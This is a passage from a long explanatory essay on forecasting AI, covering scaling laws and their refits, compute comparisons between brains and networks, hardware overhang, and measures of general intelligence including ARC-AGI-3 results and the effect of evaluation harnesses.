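Twenty years later, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew a broader conclusion from similar history. He argued that, in the long run, general methods that can use more computation beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. Researchers keep adding human knowledge because it brings quick gains, while computing power changes little over the few years a project lasts. Later the gains level off, and the added knowledge makes it harder to switch to a method that can use faster machines.

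Sutton gave four cases. In chess, deep search beat programs that tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In vision, early methods searched for edges and simple solid shapes, but researchers later replaced them with neural networks that learned their own features.

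Sutton argued that search and learning are the methods that can use almost unlimited computation. He wanted researchers to build only methods of discovery into their systems, and warned that copying the way people believe they think eventually fails.

The argument supports Moravec's view of how people are likely to find programs, but programs still matter. On speech recognition, he wrote that the effort to copy human thinking proved a waste of time once computing power was plentiful "and a means was found to put it to good use". Faster machines did not provide that means. Go programs had plenty of computing power by 1997 standards, but they broke through only when there was a way to learn which positions were good. Even the successful programs contained some human knowledge. Deep Blue scored positions using thousands of factors that people had worked out, and the vision networks have a built-in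 assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image.

Sutton also chose his cases from fields where a general method eventually won. He left out general methods that used a lot of computation and failed, so we can't infer from his history how long it usually takes for one to succeed in a field.

### Scaling laws

Since 2020, researchers have been able to measure how much more computing power helps, at least for language models. A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. To calculate the loss, researchers take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct token, drop the minus sign, and average the results. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, but this is impossible because people can often continue a sentence in several sensible ways.

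Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training text. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

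Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens require 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 6 × 10^23 operations. For this model the formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

Now suppose that someone has ten times the training compute and divides the increase evenly, so that size and text each grow by √10, or about 3.2 times:

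L = 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 = 1.86

A model with a loss of 1.94 typically gives the right token a probability of about 14.4%, and one with a loss of 1.86 gives it about 15.5%. Another tenfold increase in computing power would lower the loss by only 0.05, to 1.81. If budgets stayed the same and hardware doubled in power every 18 months, each tenfold increase would take five years.

The even split corrected a 2020 recommendation by Kaplan and colleagues. They had advised using a tenfold increase in computing power mostly to make the model larger, with 5.5 times as many parameters and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Most of their models were small, and they estimated the results of short training runs from intermediate results of longer ones, which made short training look worse than it was. Developers followed the trend towards size. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280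 billion, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of its parameters and more than four times as much text. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

Their fit needed correcting too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs by reading the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. The 2022 formula did not match the dots well. Its authors had rounded the exponent b from 0.2849 to 0.28, and their fitting program had stopped before it found the best values. The new fit was:

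L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

| Chinchilla's size and training | 2022 fit | 2024 fit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that no model can remove | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for limited training | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Predicted loss with ten times the compute | 1.86 | 1.92 |

The benefit of ten times the compute shrinks from 0.07 to 0.05. The new fit still supports the practical advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used for Chinchilla, whereas the old fit implied about 70. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts behind the formula were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the ratio stayed near 20 whichever counts they used. This ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed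 training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. A company that expects to run its model many times may prefer to train a smaller model for longer, because it costs less to run.

Forecasters need the formula to work far outside the range of the models it was based on, where its accuracy is less certain. *Skaling*, a paper from August 2026, compares it with a modified formula. In one test, the modified formula had less than a sixth of the original's error on the most distant predictions, but in another the two did about equally well.

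### From loss to ability

People use language models to answer questions or write programs, and a lower average loss does not show which of these tasks a model has become better at. A model could lower its loss by predicting common phrases better and remain just as bad at arithmetic. Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but lower in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

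*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. On just 18 of them (39%), performance rose smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, it fell, rose before falling, jumped suddenly, varied too much to predict, or showed no trend. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which of two training datasets seemed better for a task.

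Many of the tasks that did not follow a predictable trend may fail to do so only over a narrow range of losses. One reading task showed no trend across a set of models with similar losses, but did show one across another set whose losses varied more. Lourie and colleagues also acknowledged that models with the same loss tend to perform about equally well, even if one is larger and the other has seen more text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that this holds across different sizes and designs, as long as the training data stays the same. Loss is therefore a useful guide to general progress, but a poor basis for predicting when a particular ability will appear.

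Small differences in loss can also matter a great deal. By the formula, Gopher's loss is only 0.03 to 0.06 higher than Chinchilla's, depending on the fit, but their MMLU scores differ by 7.6 percentage points.

The writer Ramez Naam objected that intelligence gets harder to increase as it grows. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence *x* takes *x*² units of work. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can do twice the team's work, so it can design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.4, which is only about 70% of its own level.

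*Complexity no Bar to AI* answers that such calculations assume fixed resources and perfect solutions. Finding the exact shortest route through a list of cities, for example, can become hopelessly slow as the list grows. But by 2007, programs had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Accepting that small error saved an enormous amount of computing. The example weakens Naam's claim that hard problems must hold machines back, though finding the route took a better method as well as faster hardware.

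### Ranking brains and networks by the computing they learn with

Scaling laws compare language models with each other. In 2022 Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and neuroscience, proposed a rule that would cover brains as well. He claimed that the ability of the best systems roughly follows the total computing they do while learning:

total computing = operations per second × seconds of learning

For a honey bee, he multiplied a billion synapses by 100 operations per second and by a million seconds of growing up, which gives 10^17. His other estimates include:

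| System | What it does | Operations while learning |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Crawls, finds food | 10^11 |
| Honey bee | Flies, forages | 10^17 |
| AlexNet | Recognises images | 5 × 10^17 |
| Cat | Hunts, plays, explores | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | Plans, uses tools | 2 × 10^22 |
| VPT | Plays Minecraft | 5 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | Writes and answers questions | 3 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | Writes and answers questions | 6 × 10^23 |
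| Human | General intelligence | 10^25 |

Cannell extended the trend in training compute and expected AI to match ravens between 2016 and 2024 and humans between 2026 and 2032. He gave a 75% chance of human-level AI by 2032. His rule resembles the lowest of Cotra's biological anchors, but he tried to support it with many animals and networks instead of the human brain alone.

He also argued that no special human program should be necessary. The main parts of the human brain exist in other mammals, and evolution had little time to invent a new design after our ancestors separated from the other apes. In his view, humans have an enlarged primate brain and a long childhood, and through language each child benefits from what earlier generations learned. If he is right, much of the difference between animals and people comes from more computing and better data.

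The order of the animals is hard to dispute, but the brain figures depend on the assumption of 100 operations per second for each synapse. Cannell accepted that an average synapse receives only about one signal per second. He used the higher figure because an ordinary artificial network does arithmetic for every connection, whether or not there is a signal. If we count only the signals, every brain figure in the table drops a hundredfold, which keeps the animals in the same order but makes the date when machines catch up with them earlier. The human total falls to 10^23, below GPT-3.

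Readers objected most to Cannell's ranking of abilities, which came from his own judgement. He had first written that VPT, which learned from 70,000 hours of video, played Minecraft as well as expert humans. An organiser of a Minecraft competition for AI systems called this wildly false, and Cannell corrected it to say only that VPT could make diamond tools. The organiser still placed VPT well below a cat, because the real world is far more varied than a game and VPT might have memorised common human strategies. Another reader thought Gato, a DeepMind network that performs many tasks, was less capable than a lizard, while Cannell thought it was closer to a raven. The table can't strictly test the rule when informed people disagree this much about one system.

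One of Cannell's own entries shows a limit to the rule. The computers that secured the Ethereum cryptocurrency between 2018 and 2022 performed the equivalent of about 5 × 10^28 operations, 5,000 times his total for a human, and learned nothing. He wrote that the rule applies only to flexible and efficient networks with good learning methods, and he expected most projects with as much computing as a brain to fail to produce general intelligence. With those conditions, we can use total computing to identify which systems have a chance, but we still need to know whether somebody has found the right program.

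### Better programs on the same hardware

Algorithmic progress is the part of the improvement that comes from better programs and training methods. Researchers usually measure it by estimating how much more computing power the old method would need to match the new one. Chinchilla is a convenient example because it used the same amount of training compute as Gopher and differed mainly in how its designers divided that compute between model size and training data.

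By the 2024 fit, a model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would need about 2.2 trillion parameters to match Chinchilla's predicted loss, so Chinchilla's better division of compute between model size and data was worth roughly eight times Gopher's compute. The 2022 fit with its unrounded exponents gives more than 400 times. With the rounded values in the 2022 paper, no model is large enough, because 300 billion tokens leave the predicted loss at 1.941 or higher and Chinchilla's is 1.937.

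These three answers describe the same improvement and rest on largely the same experiments. A small change in an exponent has little effect near the measured data but a huge effect on estimates of how much computing power an old method would need to match a much better one. This sensitivity helps to explain why estimates of algorithmic progress, including those from 2025 and 2026, differ so widely. Estimates also depend on the scale of the comparison. A method that makes better use of large amounts of text saves little computing power in a small experiment and a great deal in a large one, so no single rate applies to both. Some estimates count only improvements in the method of initial training, while others also count better data or the practice that a model gets afterwards.

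The difference matters for a forecast. If the compute needed for training halves every three years, the slower end of Cotra's assumption, it falls by a factor of about 10 over ten years, compared with about 1,000 if it halves every year.

Training compute can fall for a while even as models become more capable. GPT-5 reportedly used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025. This fits Redwood Research's view that OpenAI was gaining more from reinforcement learning than from bigger initial training. Computing power may still have mattered, since a company may run many compute-heavy experiments before it finds a way to train the final model with less.

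The same computer can also run better models than it could a few years ago. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 7 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, so a good laptop can hold it. The 2024 fit predicts these losses:

| Model | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 140 billion | 2.17 |
| 7 billion parameters | 1.4 trillion | 2.07 |
| 7 billion parameters | 14 trillion | 2.03 |
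| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 300 billion | 2.01 |

With enough training, the laptop's model nearly matches one 25 times its size, which no laptop of 2020 could hold. The last of the small models lies far outside the range of the experiments, so its figure is only a rough guide. The laptop does no more operations per token than before, because somebody else has done the extra computing in advance, as Moravec had expected for robots. According to the formula, even unlimited text would not bring the small model below 2.00. Going lower on the same laptop would take better data or a better design.

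A laptop's computing power is a poor measure of what it will be able to do, because its owner can download a more capable program without changing how the laptop's computing power compares with that of a dog's brain.

### Hardware overhang

If machines lack the right program rather than computing power, hardware keeps improving while people look for that program. This creates a hardware overhang, in which more computing power is available than a good program would need. Machines' ability could then jump once somebody finds the program.

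Suppose a $1,000 machine becomes fast enough to run a human-level program, but nobody finds the program until ten years later. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a $1,000 machine will then be about 100 times faster than necessary. Its owner could run one copy at 100 times the original speed, or 100 copies at once if the machine had enough memory. If the program had been found as soon as the hardware was fast enough, people would have had those ten years to get used to slow and expensive versions.

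McCarthy's position implies an extreme overhang. If the computers of the 1970s were fast enough for human-level intelligence, as he believed, then today's cheap machines are millions of times faster than the right program needs. His view is a reason to expect a long wait for that program, but it also implies a more dramatic change once the program is found.

There have been smaller overhangs. When AI researchers moved beyond 1 MIPS in the 1990s, several methods that had looked hopeless began to work. Christiano's comparison implies that the hardware of 1995 could have played better chess with a better program. But programmers improved chess programs in many small steps, so the spare computing power led to better play gradually, over two decades.

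A sudden jump therefore requires the program to arrive nearly complete. If useful but inferior versions come first, people will use the spare hardware for those, and ability will rise gradually. The scaling laws suggest a gradual rise for language models, whose loss falls smoothly as computing power grows. Training also uses much of the spare computing power. A program that takes 10^25 operations to train cannot appear on a laptop by surprise, even if the laptop can run it afterwards, because somebody must first assemble a data centre for the training.

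However, training creates an overhang of its own. It takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, while running the finished model takes about 2. In the time a computer needs to train a model like Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, it could in principle run the finished model on 4.2 trillion. A person who handled 100,000 tokens a day would need about 115,000 years to process that many. Whoever trains the first human-level model will probably have enough hardware to run many copies at once.

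The critic with the laptop and the dog may be right that only the program is missing. If so, nobody can tell from the laptop's computing power when the program will arrive, but once it does, people will already have machines that can run it.

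## From success at tasks to general intelligence

People would be able to recognise the missing program only by watching it do particular tasks. They judge one another in the same way. An employer who hires a good mathematician expects her to learn the office software too, and is usually right. The same expectation often fails with machines. Deep Blue, for example, was very good at chess but could not play draughts.

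### Why one test tells us about a person

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), a paper by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, reports that people who do well on tests of one mental ability, such as reasoning, language, spatial thinking or finding patterns, tend to do well on tests of the others. The psychologist Charles Spearman called the factor common to these abilities *g*, for general intelligence.

A correlation lets us predict one score from another. If two tests have a correlation of *r*, and somebody scores *z* standard deviations above average on one, the best guess for the other is

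expected score = *r* × *z*

Suppose that vocabulary and spatial reasoning have a correlation of 0.5. People who are two standard deviations above average in vocabulary, ahead of about 98% of people, should on average be one standard deviation above average in spatial reasoning, ahead of about 84%. This prediction applies only to the population in which psychologists measured the correlation. A machine doesn't belong to that population, so we can't infer anything about its spatial reasoning from its vocabulary score until somebody has tested many similar machines on both.

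François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, explained in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) why we can infer general intelligence from skill at a task when the one doing it is a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that could also be used to learn other things. But a programmer can give a machine the same skill without giving it those abilities.

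Chollet compared intelligence with physical fitness. If we tested people on sprinting, swimming and sit-ups, the results would correlate, so a fast sprint would be a fair sign of general fitness. The same inference fails for a machine such as a car, which covers 100 metres faster than any sprinter but cannot swim.

Intelligence tests have the same weakness when machines take them, because their designers assume that people have not practised the questions. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric puzzles like those in such tests. He could study the puzzles beforehand, work out a method and program it. In Chollet's view, the programmer passes the test in such cases, and the program only records his solution.

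### Performance and competence

In 2017, the roboticist Rodney Brooks described the mistake of inferring competence from performance in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, published in MIT Technology Review. By performance he meant success at a particular task, and by competence the wider ability we would expect of a person who succeeded at it. If a stranger tells us that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume she also knows what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far a person can throw one, and whether a three-month-old baby can play. The image-labelling programs of the time produced the same caption but could answer none of these questions.

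In an earlier essay, *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) used the example of a photo of a baby with a stuffed toy. A program could label the photo correctly, but it might also have labelled a collage of scattered body parts as a baby, and its answer was no use to a robot that had to pick the baby up. He made the same point about chess programs. A laptop could beat any human player but, unlike a human teacher, could not explain in general terms why a kind of move was good.

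Current language models that accept images can caption a photo like the one in the Frisbee example and answer all of Brooks's questions about it. This doesn't refute his distinction, because nobody could have inferred those answers from the caption alone. Researchers had to build systems that could answer questions, then put the questions to them. A good way to test competence is to follow Brooks and ask a machine that has succeeded at a task about things that any person who succeeded would know.

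Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, described the same error in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She argued that people wrongly place narrow and general intelligence on one continuum, so any impressive result seems to bring general AI closer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy". His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

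Part of Mitchell's evidence was shortcut learning, in which a system learns statistical patterns that give the right answers on a test for the wrong reasons. Test names can make this easy to miss. By 2021, machines had beaten the measured human scores on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset and the General Language Understanding Evaluation, leading to headlines that computers were better than humans at reading. Mitchell replied that the tests covered only very limited versions of the abilities they were named for, and that a system could exploit patterns in the questions. The human scores typically came from paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website, so the comparison with people was also narrow.

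Mitchell's list of supposed first steps included both Deep Blue and GPT-3, which look rather different in hindsight. Deep Blue's methods worked for chess and similar games, while developers extended GPT-3's approach into systems that write programs, answer questions about images and work on mathematics. It is a fallacy to call every success a first step, but some are, and identifying them can take years.

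### Legg and Hutter's measure

One way to avoid judging a machine by a single task is to judge it by all of them. After reviewing definitions by psychologists, Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then wrote this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

- π is the agent, which can be a person, an animal or a program. It receives observations and chooses actions.
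- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It answers each action with a new observation and a reward.
- V(μ,π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.
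- Σ means that we add up the weighted results for every environment that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter used rewards because an agent may not understand instructions, which is also why dog trainers use treats.

Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight for two reasons. There are infinitely many environments, so equal weights would not give a usable total. They also wanted to reward agents for preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, as Occam's razor recommends. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but its fifth is 58. On an intelligence test, 10 is the correct answer because the rule behind it is simpler.

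Consider an invented world with only three environments, a chess program that plays perfectly and does nothing else, and a beginner who is mediocre at everything:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Chess program | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a biased coin | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Escaping a small maze | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.001 | 0.075 |

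The beginner's total is about 77 times the chess program's. Legg and Hutter similarly rated a very simple learner, which keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation, above Deep Blue because it can exploit easy patterns in almost any environment.

Nobody can calculate Υ for a real system, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter presented it as a definition and left practical tests for later. The result also depends on the choice of reference computer. If the computer in our example had a built-in two-bit command for chess, chess would have a weight of 1/4 and the chess program would easily score highest. Legg and Hutter noted that switching between reasonable reference computers changes every complexity by at most a small constant, but even ten bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

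*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds an objection to the preference for simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's total score depends almost entirely on those with a complexity of 100 bits or less. An agent could therefore score well while being helpless in nearly every environment.

Legg and Hutter were also unsure how well a person would score on Υ. Much of the human brain specialises in handling signals from human senses, and they thought some learning programs might not score far below a person. A machine could then overtake humans on Υ before it could do most human jobs, or long after. The formula also does not account for computing power. The highest-scoring agent, a theoretical one called AIXI, considers every possible environment before each action, and no computer could run it.

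### Chollet's measure

Chollet rejected measuring intelligence on one absolute scale. He thought that human intelligence was broad but still specialised, and gave route-finding as an example. People are very good at finding a short route through a modest number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a programmer could write. He therefore proposed measuring machines over a stated range of tasks, those that people can do.

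His main concern was that developers can "buy" skill. They can build in knowledge of the task, as the ANALOGY program's author did, or supply enormous amounts of practice. In principle, a program could master any video game with a huge table of situations and the right response to each. It would respond to a new situation by looking up the most similar one in the table, with no understanding beyond those entries.

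His example of skill gained through huge amounts of training is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. But it could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and when OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Chollet defined the intelligence of a system as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. The measure takes account of the system's prior knowledge, its experience and how far each task differs from what it has met before. For a single task of fixed difficulty, a simplified version is

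efficiency = skill ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose three systems all score 80 on an unfamiliar game. We measure their prior knowledge of the game and their experience of it in the same arbitrary units of information:

| System | Score | Prior knowledge | Experience | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 80 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Heavily trained system | 80 | 10 | 990 | 0.08 |
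| Hand-built system | 80 | 990 | 10 | 0.08 |

A test that reports only scores makes the three systems look equal, although the quick learner is 50 times as efficient as the other two. The difference should show when all three move to a new game and get only ten units of experience. The quick learner will probably reach a good score again, while the heavily trained system will need another long period of training and the hand-built one will need its engineers to adapt it.

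Chollet's measure is hard to apply to language models because they are trained on a large part of the internet, and nobody can say exactly how much of that text counts as experience of a particular task. The same problem arises to a lesser degree when measuring people, since a lifetime of handling objects helps with almost any puzzle. Chollet's solution was to use puzzles that need only the knowledge infants seem to have. This includes knowing that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, and being able to count small collections and compare shapes.

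### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

Chollet's paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of puzzles built on these principles. ARC Prize, an organisation he co-founded, released the third generation, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It presents turn-based games without instructions, so players have to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the organisation first tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The score takes into account how many actions a player needs, because a machine that tries everything until something works has learned less than one that quickly grasps the rules.

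Scores rose quickly. ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark, revised in April, gives 0.5% as the best score at release. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, and in July ARC Prize reported 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, and 99.9% on the same day with different software around it.

That software is called a harness. It shows the model the state of the game and passes the model's moves back. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories so that they still fit. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

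| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 percentage points higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. It also corrects a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which TNW's own launch coverage had repeated. Sol used the Standard harness, so its score should be compared with the 62.7% Astra scored on that harness.

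OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining reasoning and condensing histories had tripled the company's scores. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six with OpenAI's harness.

The Standard harness score is fairer for comparing companies, since every model plays under the same conditions. For comparing models with people, the adapter score is arguably fairer, because a human player remembers what she was thinking one move ago without having to write it down. According to ARC Prize, the adapter gives the model memory but no hints about the games, so TNW goes too far in its headline by crediting the harness instead of the model. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to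 succeed with the Standard harness.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The human median included only players who completed the level, so it is a harder standard than the typical tester's performance. In a statement in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize described the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize said it had expected efficiency to remain a difference between humans and AI. It now finds that once a leading model has learned the rules of a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

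In another experiment, Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a route-finder, then added code to handle combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. Chollet's 2019 paper distinguishes an intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces for a particular task. In earlier examples, the engineers were the intelligent system and the machine was their product, but in the maze game Astra did the engineers' part of the work.

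This is good evidence against Chollet's 2019 view that deep learning systems could handle only situations close to their training data. He allowed that later methods might do better, but said that high skill alone would not prove it and researchers would have to measure how well a system generalised. ARC-AGI-3 is a test meant to measure this, and Astra passed it.

The test records the actions a model takes in each game, but it still doesn't measure how much the model practised similar games beforehand, which Chollet also wanted to count. ARC Prize withheld the test games, but it publishes others in the same format, and developers can train on those or invent their own.

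A system that uses few actions can still be expensive to run. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same sum would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that, on the ARC benchmarks more generally, systems of similar accuracy differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

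*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the further objection that tests like ARC may measure a talent for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. ARC Prize largely accepts this limit and does not claim that Astra is an AGI. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Astra's result therefore supports a claim about learning unfamiliar games quickly, a much broader ability than playing chess but still far short of everything people learn.

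### Do machines have a *g* factor?

If scores on different tests correlated across AI models as they do across people, we could infer more about a model from one good score. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (David Ilić, 2023) looked for such correlations in two public leaderboards, the larger of which covered 1,232 models, and found a single factor that accounted for 85% of the variation in performance. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors instead: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

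The correlations let us predict how a new language model will do on one text-based test from its results on others. Their cause is less mysterious than *g* might suggest, because a developer who trains a larger model on more text usually improves it at many things at once. Ilić found a correlation of 0.49 between a model's size and its score on the general factor, so size alone accounts for about a quarter of the variation in that score. The models also resemble each other more than people do, since many entries on such leaderboards are modified versions of a few originals.

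Leaderboards based on written questions cannot show whether the factor extends to other kinds of work. A model could lead on every written test and still be unable to run a shop for a month. Chollet made the related argument that adding more tasks to a collection of tests doesn't turn it from a test of skill into a test of general ability if developers know all the tasks in advance and can prepare for them.

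In a 2024 study of 591 models and 12 tests, Ilić and Gilles Gignac again found a general factor, but left open whether it reflected intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has already learned. Scores alone can't show which it is, for the same reason they couldn't distinguish the three systems in the table above.

### An uneven profile

Another approach is to list the main human abilities and test a machine on each. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as AI that matches the breadth and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human intelligence, and counted each as 10% of the total score. The theory places *g* above broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and visual processing.

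GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A person that good at mathematics would almost certainly remember meeting a colleague yesterday. GPT-5 retained nothing it learned from one conversation to the next unless other software saved notes for it.

Hendrycks and colleagues warned that developers can hide a weakness like this by relying on a strength, for example by giving a model a very long text to work from instead of a memory. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate how much such support can matter.

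The total hides some of the unevenness in the separate scores. A machine with full marks for nine abilities and none for long-term memory would score 90%, although it could never learn a job by doing it. The choice of abilities is also open to dispute. Chollet argued in 2019 that tests of machines should not strictly follow the categories psychologists use for people. He also wanted to test only the ability to learn new skills and exclude abilities that come from experience, such as reading and writing. Some of GPT-5's highest scores are for abilities he would exclude.

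Like Winfield, Kevin Kelly thought that intelligence has more than one dimension. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he drew the more radical conclusion that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. A search engine stores more pages than any person can remember, but nobody calls it a superhuman mind. Kelly also claimed that engineering always involves trade-offs, so no single machine will do everything better than humans do.

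Kelly is right that if a machine is better at some things and a person at others, no fact settles which is smarter overall. But a machine that did better than people on every dimension of intelligence would be smarter however we weighted the dimensions. Kelly's trade-offs are a reason to doubt that engineers can build such a machine, though it might have to give up less than a person does because it can have far more memory and energy than a human brain.

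### The complaint about moving standards

Supporters of AI often reply that critics redefine intelligence whenever a machine succeeds. The writer Pamela McCorduck described how, whenever somebody got a computer to do something such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'". *Superintelligence is already here, today* argues that the definition has shifted in this way over a century. People once counted fast calculation and a good memory as intelligence, but after computers surpassed them at both, they reserved the word for what machines still could not do, such as reasoning and conversation.

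Chollet answered that McCorduck's complaint confuses intelligence with its products. The researchers who worked out how to make a computer play chess used their intelligence, and the program was the product. *Superintelligence is already here, today* itself acknowledges that early computers were powerful but very narrow, which is a respectable reason for changing the standard.

Critics may also learn what a test measures when a machine passes it. In 1973, the AI pioneer Allen Newell listed the abilities that people use in chess, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Many researchers assumed that a chess machine would need them too, until fast search proved enough. Someone who had expected a chess champion to be generally intelligent was then right to drop chess as a test, just as a doctor is right to stop using a blood test that healthy people fail.

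The complaint is fair against a critic who drops a test without finding any such shortcut, or who never says which successes would count. Mitchell quoted a specific example from the psychologist Gary Marcus, who named charades as a game that is easy for people and hard for machines because it takes acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking. If a robot learned to play charades well with strangers, a critic who had relied on this example should either concede the point or show how the robot managed without those abilities.

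ARC Prize mostly avoids the charge. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a machine was an AGI. It also publicly admitted that its prediction about efficiency was wrong. Its plans for the next test are more open to criticism. It is considering how to test AI systems for open-ended innovation and the ability to improve themselves, but it defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Most people never make an important invention, so a machine that failed a demanding test of innovation might still meet that definition.

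Standards can also become looser. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that some performance-based definitions are so loose that existing systems already meet them. *Superintelligence is already here, today* claims that superintelligence exists but acknowledges that people are still better at some things. Bostrom's definition is much stricter, since it sets the standard well above the most gifted people. Under the looser definition, a machine doesn't have to match people across the range of things they do, and superintelligence has already arrived, so there is no future arrival to forecast.

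## Whether machines are as smart as a dog

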